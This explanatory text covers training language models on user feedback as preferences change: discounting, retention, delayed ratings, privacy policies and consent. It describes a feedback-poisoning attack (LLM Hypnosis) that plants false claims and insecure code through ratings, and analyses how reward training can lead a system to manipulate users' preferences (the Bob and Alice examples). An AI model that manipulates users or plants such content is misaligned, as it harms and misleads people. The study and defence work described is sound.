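Discounting older reactions makes the estimate noisier, because it effectively depends on fewer reactions. With a discount of $\gamma$, the estimate is about as noisy as one from $(1+\gamma)/(1-\gamma)$ equally weighted reactions, or 99 for a discount of 0.98. The total error in the table combines this noise with the error from outdated reactions.

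| Discount | Estimate (true value 10%) | Equivalent reactions | Standard error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 350 | 1.6 points | 57 points |
| 0.98 | 21% | 99 | 3.0 points | 11 points |
| 0.95 | 10.5% | 39 | 4.8 points | 4.8 points |
| 0.90 | 10% | 19 | 6.9 points | 6.9 points |

Of these discounts, 0.95 works best, but only because the preference changed 100 reactions ago. If it had never changed, a discount of 0.95 would produce three times the error of equal weights.

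Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, added such a discount to DPO. If $t_i$ is the time step at which someone judged pair $i$ and $T$ is the present, the loss of non-stationary DPO is

$$L = \sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\,L_{\mathrm{DPO},i},$$

where $L_{\mathrm{DPO},i}$ is the ordinary DPO loss for that pair. With a discount of 0.95, a pair that is 50 steps older than the newest one has 8% of its weight.

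The researchers also prove a guarantee for a simplified policy that depends linearly on $d$ features of the prompt and answer. It concerns regret, the difference in average reward between the trained policy and the best policy for today's preferences. With high probability and up to logarithmic factors, regret is at most of the order of

$$d\,\sqrt{B}\;n^{-1/4},$$

where $n$ is the number of pairs and $B$ limits how far the best policy's parameters have moved in total. For fixed preferences, standard bounds shrink as $n^{-1/2}$. Halving the bound therefore takes 16 times as much data under drift, compared with 4 times without it.

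The proof sets the discount to $1-\sqrt{B/(dT)}$. With 8 features, 100 time steps and a total drift of 2, the discount is 0.95, and it falls to 0.90 if the drift is four times as large. The developer must therefore know an upper limit on the total drift in advance. The guarantee also assumes a roughly constant number of pairs per time step. If users' preferences keep changing at a steady rate, $B$ grows in proportion to $n$ and the bound grows as $n^{1/4}$, so it guarantees nothing for those users.

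In experiments with Llama 2 7B, Son and colleagues simulated drift by labelling older pairs with one reward model and newer pairs with another. When most preferences flipped shortly before the present, their method predicted current preferences up to 20 points more accurately than ordinary DPO. Without drift, the two methods did equally well. When opinions shifted gradually from American to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones, their method was more than 60% accurate, compared with around 55% for DPO. But in one set of tests the researchers calculated the discount from the date of the change, which a developer with real logs wouldn't know.

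Discounting older interactions can also lead a model to treat a temporary situation as a lasting change of preference. If a teacher wants long answers during term but brief ones over the summer, the model would have to relearn the preference for long answers when term resumes.

### Keeping preferences that still apply

A model trained online discounts old evidence even without a formula, since each update can overwrite earlier ones. This helped in the simulation by Kleine Buening and colleagues, where the user's preferred style flipped, but it is harmful when the earlier preference still holds. Continual alignment therefore adds a retention term to the loss for current preferences:

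$$\min_\theta\; L_{\text{current}}(\theta) + \lambda\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta).$$

*Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes three common ways to retain what a model has learned. Developers can mix old examples into the new training data, penalise changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, or put new knowledge into separate modules. The paper adds that continual alignment must also weigh competing preferences instead of treating everything old as equally worth keeping. For a user who has switched from short answers to long ones, retaining the old preference would be a mistake. If the current preference for brevity is 10% and the retained one is 90%, minimising squared errors with a retention weight of $\lambda = 0.25$ gives a compromise of 26%.

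*LifeAlign* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on six preference datasets in sequence, covering instructions, human-like answers, harmlessness, helpfulness, safety and truthfulness, with the goal of doing well on all datasets seen so far. It mixed in stored examples from earlier tasks and multiplied each pair's DPO loss by $(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct preference. This concentrates training on pairs the model hasn't yet learned or has forgotten. A pair with $p = 0.5$ keeps a quarter of its loss, while a pair with $p = 0.95$ keeps 0.25%.

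After each task, LifeAlign also filters the change in the weights. It keeps the main directions of the change, removes the rest as noise, and halves whatever lies along the directions of earlier updates. To measure forgetting, the researchers compared each earlier task's score at the end with its score just after the model had learned it. The average difference is called backward transfer, and a negative value means forgetting. These scores average two measures of word overlap with reference answers and the ratings of an AI judge:

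| Training method | Backward transfer | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| One dataset after another, no protection | −13.36 | 22.34 |
| CPPO, an earlier method for continual RLHF | −8.40 | 25.89 |
| Replay of stored examples | −4.46 | 32.22 |
| L2P, which learns separate prompts | +1.85 | 18.81 |
| LifeAlign | +0.91 | 37.67 |
| All six datasets together | Not applicable | 38.00 |

LifeAlign forgot almost nothing and performed close to the model trained on everything at once. Backward transfer isn't enough on its own to judge a method, because a model that learns little, as L2P did, has little to forget. Filtering the weight changes improved backward transfer more than modifying the loss did. By the AI judge's ratings, backward transfer was −7.02 with neither, −4.47 with the modified loss alone, −0.01 with filtering alone and +1.31 with both.

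These six datasets contain curated preference labels, and a good model should satisfy all of them at once. The experiment therefore tests whether a model forgets earlier preferences, not whether it adapts when preferences change. When a preference reverses, the necessary update lies along the same line as the old one but points the opposite way, and LifeAlign would halve it. A system for real users would have to decide which earlier preferences still apply before protecting them.

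### Judgements that change after use

A person's rating of an answer can also change when their preference hasn't, because they learn more about the answer. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied this with BITE, a browser extension that prompts people to rate chatbot conversations twice. The first prompt appears after a conversation about one of nine topics, such as travel, shopping or homework. The second appears when the user opens an email that is on the same topic and shares enough words with the conversation. In the intended case, someone asks for travel advice, books a hotel and opens the confirmation email. BITE then shows them the old conversation and prompts them to say whether they would now rate it differently.

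Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, of which 71 received both ratings, on average 44 hours apart. Homework and assignments made up 69% of the recorded conversations. The ratings used a five-point scale:

| Quality | Ratings raised | Ratings lowered | Mean change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | −0.32 | Above 0.1 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | −0.38 | 0.045 |
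| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | −0.28 | Above 0.1 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | −0.75 | 0.068 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | +0.21 | 0.083 |

People changed their relevance ratings in about three quarters of the conversations and their trust ratings in more than half, mostly downwards. In interviews, they gave plausible reasons. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned from a colleague that the policy no longer existed. Another raised their ratings of an answer about a school project after consulting several papers.

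The statistical evidence is weak. Only the change in trust passes the usual threshold of 0.05, and five independent tests would have about a 21% chance of producing at least one result this strong by luck. The p-value of 0.068 for clarity is also puzzling. If 29 independent changes all went downwards, the p-value would be far below one in a million, whereas the test gives 0.068 for just four. The researchers may have tested averages per participant, which would be sensible because one person's ratings are not independent, but the paper doesn't explain this.

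The study also doesn't show that acting on the answers caused the changes. An email on the same topic doesn't prove that anybody acted, as Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge, and no comparison group re-rated answers without such an event. Being asked repeatedly may have made people more critical, as one participant reported. Still, the study demonstrates a practical way to collect delayed judgements. For training, a delayed judgement should replace the first rating of that answer, since discounting the first rating would leave the mistake in the data. But at Cursor's pace of retraining, the model that produced the answer would be about nine versions old after 44 hours.

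### Preferences that the system changes

Discounting and retention both assume that preferences change for reasons outside the model's control, but a chatbot can cause these changes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this by making the reward function depend on the person's state of mind $\theta_t$, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. (Here $\theta$ no longer stands for weights.) Each action by the system affects both the world and the person's next state of mind.

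In one of their examples, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He dislikes them at first and rates the first exposure at −100. It turns him into a believer, and he rates every later one at +100. If showing him nothing is worth 0, the value of ten exposures depends on whose judgement counts:

| Judgement that counts | Value of ten exposures | Best action |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at the start | $10 \times (-100) = -1{,}000$ | Show nothing |
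| Bob's at each moment | $-100 + 9 \times 100 = 800$ | Show them |
| Bob's at the end | $10 \times 100 = 1{,}000$ | Show them |

Carroll and colleagues argue that training a recommender system on clicks with reinforcement learning implicitly scores each recommendation by the user's preferences at that moment. The training therefore rewards the system for making users easier to please. Training a chatbot over long periods on heart reactions or return visits would reward the same behavior.

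Counting only the earlier preference would protect Bob, but it can also preserve preferences that were bad to begin with. If Bob already believed in conspiracy theories when the developer learned his preferences, the system would keep showing them to him. A therapy chatbot trained on a client's initial preferences might encourage unhealthy ways of thinking that the client would otherwise have come to question. Using the initial preference doesn't remove the incentive to influence people either. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. Judged by that initial preference, his assistant should motivate him to become one, even though he would dislike being one.

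Going by people's later preferences respects their freedom to change their minds. For example, Alice might ask her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, then later want to order fast food. If the assistant refused, her earlier preference would override her current one. But an assistant rewarded for her later satisfaction might learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. She would end up truly satisfied with an outcome that would have horrified her at the start.

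A shorter planning horizon can reduce these incentives. If the system considers only the next step, influencing Bob reduces the reward by 100 and brings no gain. But Carroll and colleagues show that short horizons can create other incentives to influence people. They compare eight definitions of alignment that allow for changing preferences, and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is so cautious that it would have the system do nothing in many situations. We can't identify the right definition from the mathematics alone, because if piano lessons replaced the conspiracy theories and the numbers stayed the same, many people would approve of a system that helped Bob through the unpleasant first lesson.

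The discount in non-stationary DPO is therefore partly a moral choice. Son and colleagues explicitly give priority to present preferences, while a retention term gives more weight to earlier ones. Suppose the 100 recent reactions in the brevity example favour long answers because an update made the answers longer and people got used to them. The log would look the same if they had changed their minds on their own. The developer could measure how much of the change came from the update by keeping a random group on the older model. To learn whether the change was welcome, the developer would have to ask people before and after it, and would still have to choose which answers to follow if the two sets differed.

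## Misleading feedback and consent to the use of conversations

Learning from users' reactions assumes that the reactions are sincere. But anyone with an account can give a false answer a thumbs-up or "correct" a true one, and a model trained on all users' feedback may then repeat the falsehood to other people.

### What one account can plant

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tests how much damage one ordinary user could do. The attacker can't write the model's answers or edit its training data, but can influence the answers through prompts and use ratings to reward those that contain a planted claim.

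The researchers trained Zephyr-7B, an open model, with KTO on 2,000 examples. One in ten carried the attacker's ratings, and the rest were ordinary preference data from UltraFeedback. They then tested the model without the attacker's prompts:

| Planted content | Chosen from two options | Given in reply to open questions |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about an invented animal | Rose from 5% to as much as 65% | No effect |
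| False financial news | Rose from 34% to 81% | No effect |
| Code without a security check | Rose to 53% | 60% |

The two-option questions make the attack look stronger than it was, since guessing would give 50%. A model that picks the invented animal 65% of the time no longer reliably gives the right answer, but it hasn't firmly learned the wrong one. Even when half of 10,000 training examples were planted, the claim appeared in only 16% of open-ended answers. The insecure code is more worrying because it appeared in open-ended tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the model could already write such code, so training only had to change which version it favored. The model's score on a short test of general knowledge barely changed, so an ordinary benchmark would not have revealed the attack.

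The paper describes the results with DPO as comparable, but the planted claim appeared in about 11% of answers to two-option questions and 5% of answers to open ones. The attack therefore seems to depend heavily on the training method.

### Whether a large audience dilutes the attack

ChatGPT has more than 900 million users. If 1% of them rated one answer each, an attacker's 200 ratings would be one in every 45,000 ratings. In the experiments, however, adding ordinary feedback did little to dilute the effect of planted examples. With 100 planted examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues conclude that the number of planted examples matters more than their share. They suspect that planted examples all push the model in one direction, while feedback on other subjects pushes in unrelated directions and cancels little of their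 effect.

They tested dilution only up to a hundred to one, and a developer doesn't have to train on every rating. If the developer samples one rating in a hundred at random, only about two of 200 planted ratings will reach the training data, and the attacker would need to plant 10,000 to get 100 in. Ordinary feedback should also counteract the attack when it concerns the same question, so the easiest targets are probably obscure subjects such as an invented animal, which nobody asks about, rather than popular ones such as the stock market.

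The setting also differs from a commercial system in other ways. The researchers simulated the ratings and trained directly on them, without a reward model. In RLHF, the policy can only be rewarded for answers it writes during training, so the planted claim can't be reinforced if the policy never mentions it when asked a plain question. Companies may also have safeguards that outsiders can't examine, as Hillel and colleagues acknowledge. Their study shows that feedback can introduce false claims into a model, but it doesn't show that one person could do this to ChatGPT.

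Misleading feedback can also enter training through follow-up messages, because the self-distillation in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* can't by itself distinguish a false correction from an honest one.

### Defences and what they cost

Hillel and colleagues tested no defences, so the case for each one rests on how it should work. The simplest is to limit the weight of each account. If user $u$ gave $n_u$ ratings with losses $L_{u,i}$, the developer can minimise

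$$L = \sum_u \min\!\left(1, \frac{k}{n_u}\right)\sum_{i=1}^{n_u} L_{u,i}.$$

A cap can limit each user's total weight to that of $k$ ratings. With $k = 1$, every user has the same total weight. With $k = 5$, an account with 200 ratings counts as much as one with five, even if it belongs to a nurse who has carefully corrected 200 medical answers. An attacker can recover the full weight of 200 ratings by spreading them over 40 accounts, so the cap works only if opening accounts is difficult or expensive.

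An outlier filter flags suspicious behaviour, such as near-identical prompts or ratings that nobody else agrees with. Because attackers are rare, even an accurate filter mostly flags honest people. Suppose 100 of a million raters are attackers, and the filter catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It flags 90 attackers and 9,999 honest users. The honest users it flags are unlikely to be typical, because a specialist who corrects a common error also disagrees with the majority. And if the filter uses the current model to judge which feedback is plausible, it will remove feedback that would correct the model's existing mistakes.

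Developers can also train safety behaviour only on curated preference labels, not on user feedback. This limits hostile users' influence, but it also stops honest users from correcting needless refusals. The separation is incomplete because one set of weights produces all the answers. Meta kept a separate safety reward when it trained on heart reactions, and safety violations still rose. A separate filter on the model's output, or a fixed set of tests before each release, gives more protection. But tests cover only the problems their designers thought to look for, and a test of refusals would not detect a missing security check in otherwise working code.

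Caps also conflict with privacy, because the developer must know which ratings came from the same account. Anthropic separates feedback from the user's ID before using it, according to its article *Is my data used for model training?* A developer can apply a cap before removing the ID, but then can't trace a planted claim back to the account that submitted it.

### What developers' policies allow

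Whether users have agreed to the use of their conversations depends mostly on default settings. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, analysed 28 policies and help pages from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They concluded that all six companies appeared to train on consumers' chats by default. Four also appeared to train on children's chats, although children can't legally consent.

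Policies describe what companies may do, which is not always what they do. Amazon's written policies did not mention AI training, so the researchers relied on a notice in the chatbot's interface. Their findings for Amazon, Meta and Microsoft date from May 2025, when Microsoft offered an opt-out and Meta offered no clear one.

More recent information on the other three companies comes from Anthropic's page, OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, Google's (2026) Gemini help pages, and a September 2026 article by the technology site Notebookcheck. King and colleagues supply the storage times for Anthropic's ordinary chats and Google's default.

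| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on consumer chats | Yes, unless the user opts out | Yes, if the setting allows it | Yes, unless the user changes the setting |
| What continues with the setting off | Use of conversations the user rates | Use of rated conversations and those flagged for safety review | Use of chats to create anonymised data, and some human review for safety |
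| Storage | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days, with exceptions | Five years with training on, 30 days with it off; rated conversations up to five years | 18 months by default, 72 hours with the setting off; chats seen by reviewers up to three years |

Anthropic writes that it uses chats if people "choose to allow" it, but King and colleagues classify the setting as an opt-out. The policy took effect on 8 October 2025, according to Anthropic's list of policy updates. Before then, the company trained only on chats from users who had explicitly opted in.

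Business customers get more protection. OpenAI does not train on content from its business, education and healthcare workspaces or its API unless the customer agrees. King and colleagues found that companies typically exclude enterprise data from training, and they object that paying organisations get this privacy by default while consumers have to request it.

Pressing thumbs-down may release the entire conversation to OpenAI for training, including personal details from earlier messages, even if the user has opted out of training. This rule is easy to overlook, and the user may only have meant to report a bad answer.

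Opting out also comes too late for earlier data. OpenAI promises not to train on new conversations after a user opts out, but deleting an old conversation does not remove its influence from a model already trained on it. A company that retrained its model as often as Cursor retrains its coding agent could release more than 140 versions before a 30-day deletion deadline.

### The people who read the conversations

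In September 2026, the news site 404 Media reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read ChatGPT users' conversations (Cox, 2026). The report, *Inside 'Project Lily'*, drew on leaked internal documents and real prompts, some of which contained sensitive personal information. The contractors could see whole conversations, and they rated and criticised ChatGPT's replies, partly to train it to flatter users less and to stop presenting itself as human. Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it also uses human reviewers to improve its models.

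OpenAI replied that it tries to remove personal information before the contractors see a conversation, and acknowledged that some sensitive details get through. The contractors do not see usernames, but International Business Times Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, which summarises the investigation, says they receive a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, sometimes including a location. Removing a name gives limited protection when the remaining text describes someone's job, illness and town.

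According to the same summary, OpenAI did not directly answer when 404 Media asked whether it had ever told users about the contractors. After publication, it pointed to a page on its website. OpenAI's help page currently lists improving its models among the reasons staff and contractors may read content, unless the user has opted out. King and colleagues had already found mention of human review for training in OpenAI's policies in 2025, but they had to read six documents to work out the company's practices. One person who works with the prompts told Cox that users probably don't know, and few people read even one privacy policy.

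The contractors' ratings are curated preference labels, so a developer who avoids learning from behaviour may still use private conversations. Paid reviewers may judge flattery better than the users it is aimed at, but they have to read those users' conversations to do so.

### Consenting to traces

People give a thumbs-up deliberately and know roughly what it means. Mouse movements are continuous and mostly unconscious, and people can't avoid making them when they use a website with a mouse. The study of mouse and gaze tracking by Chang and colleagues recorded positions ten times a second. At that rate, five minutes of reading yields 3,000 positions. Users can't review these one by one, and the positions would mean little to them anyway.

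Meaningful consent also requires users to have some idea of what the developer will infer. Hesitation over a paragraph about debt might reveal a worry that the user chose not to mention, and unsteady movements might hint at a medical condition. When collecting the recordings, the developer may not know what a later model could infer from them. A website may need scroll positions to display the page, but using them later to train a model conflicts with purpose limitation, the principle that companies should use data only for the purpose for which they collected it.

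Current data-use settings were written with text in mind. OpenAI gives prompts, responses, images and files as examples of what it may use, so users have to guess whether their choice also covers behavioural traces, such as how long they paused over an answer. A separate switch for these traces, off by default, would make the choice clearer.

### Training without collecting the conversations

King and colleagues mention federated learning and differential privacy as possible technical measures but don't evaluate them. In federated learning, each device trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the changes to the weights, which the company averages. The conversation and the mouse trace stay on the device, so contractors can't read them and anyone who breaks into the company's servers can't steal them.

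The changes can still reveal something about the data that produced them. Cryptographic methods can hide each device's contribution and show the company only the total, but this prevents the company from inspecting individual contributions for signs of an attack.

Differential privacy limits what anyone could learn about one person from the trained model. The company caps the size of each person's contribution and adds random noise to the total, so that for any possible result of training,

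$$P(\text{result with the person's data}) \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(\text{result without it}).$$

Under differential privacy with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, including one person's data makes any result at most 10.5% more likely. This also limits the influence of an attacker with a single account. For 200 coordinated accounts, the limit rises to a factor of $e^{20}$, about 485 million, which gives no protection. The noise added for privacy also hides rare preferences more than common ones.

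Model size also makes training on a phone difficult. OpenClaw-RL needed eight GPUs to train and run a model with 4 billion parameters, so a phone is more likely to train a small reward model than a chatbot. Another option is for companies to collect only totals, as Baidu did with clicks and likes. Totals protect people only if many of them see the same answer, because when a chatbot writes an answer for one person, the total describes only that person.

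### Who is missing after people opt out

People who refuse to share their conversations probably differ from those who don't. Suppose 20% of users ask about their health, and half of them opt out, compared with 5% of everyone else. Health users then make up $0.10/(0.10+0.76) \approx 12\%$ of the people in the data. The developer could count each remaining health user about twice, but would have to work out how many had opted out without reading the chats of those who did. The correction also assumes that the health users who remain ask similar questions to those who opted out, but people with the most sensitive problems have the strongest reason to opt out. Excluding business accounts also means that the model learns less from people who use it at work.

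Under OpenAI's rule on ratings, conversations that users rate can enter the training data even if those users have opted out. This also distorts the data, because the model would learn about these users mainly from the answers they felt strongly about.

King and colleagues recommend that companies ask users before training on their chats. This would make consent more meaningful, but it could make the data less representative if few people agreed. Today's data is representative partly because most people leave default settings alone, so many users never chose whether to share their chats. A developer could instead invite a random sample of users, show them exactly what it would record, and pay those who accept. If most accepted, users would have shared the data voluntarily and it would be reasonably representative.
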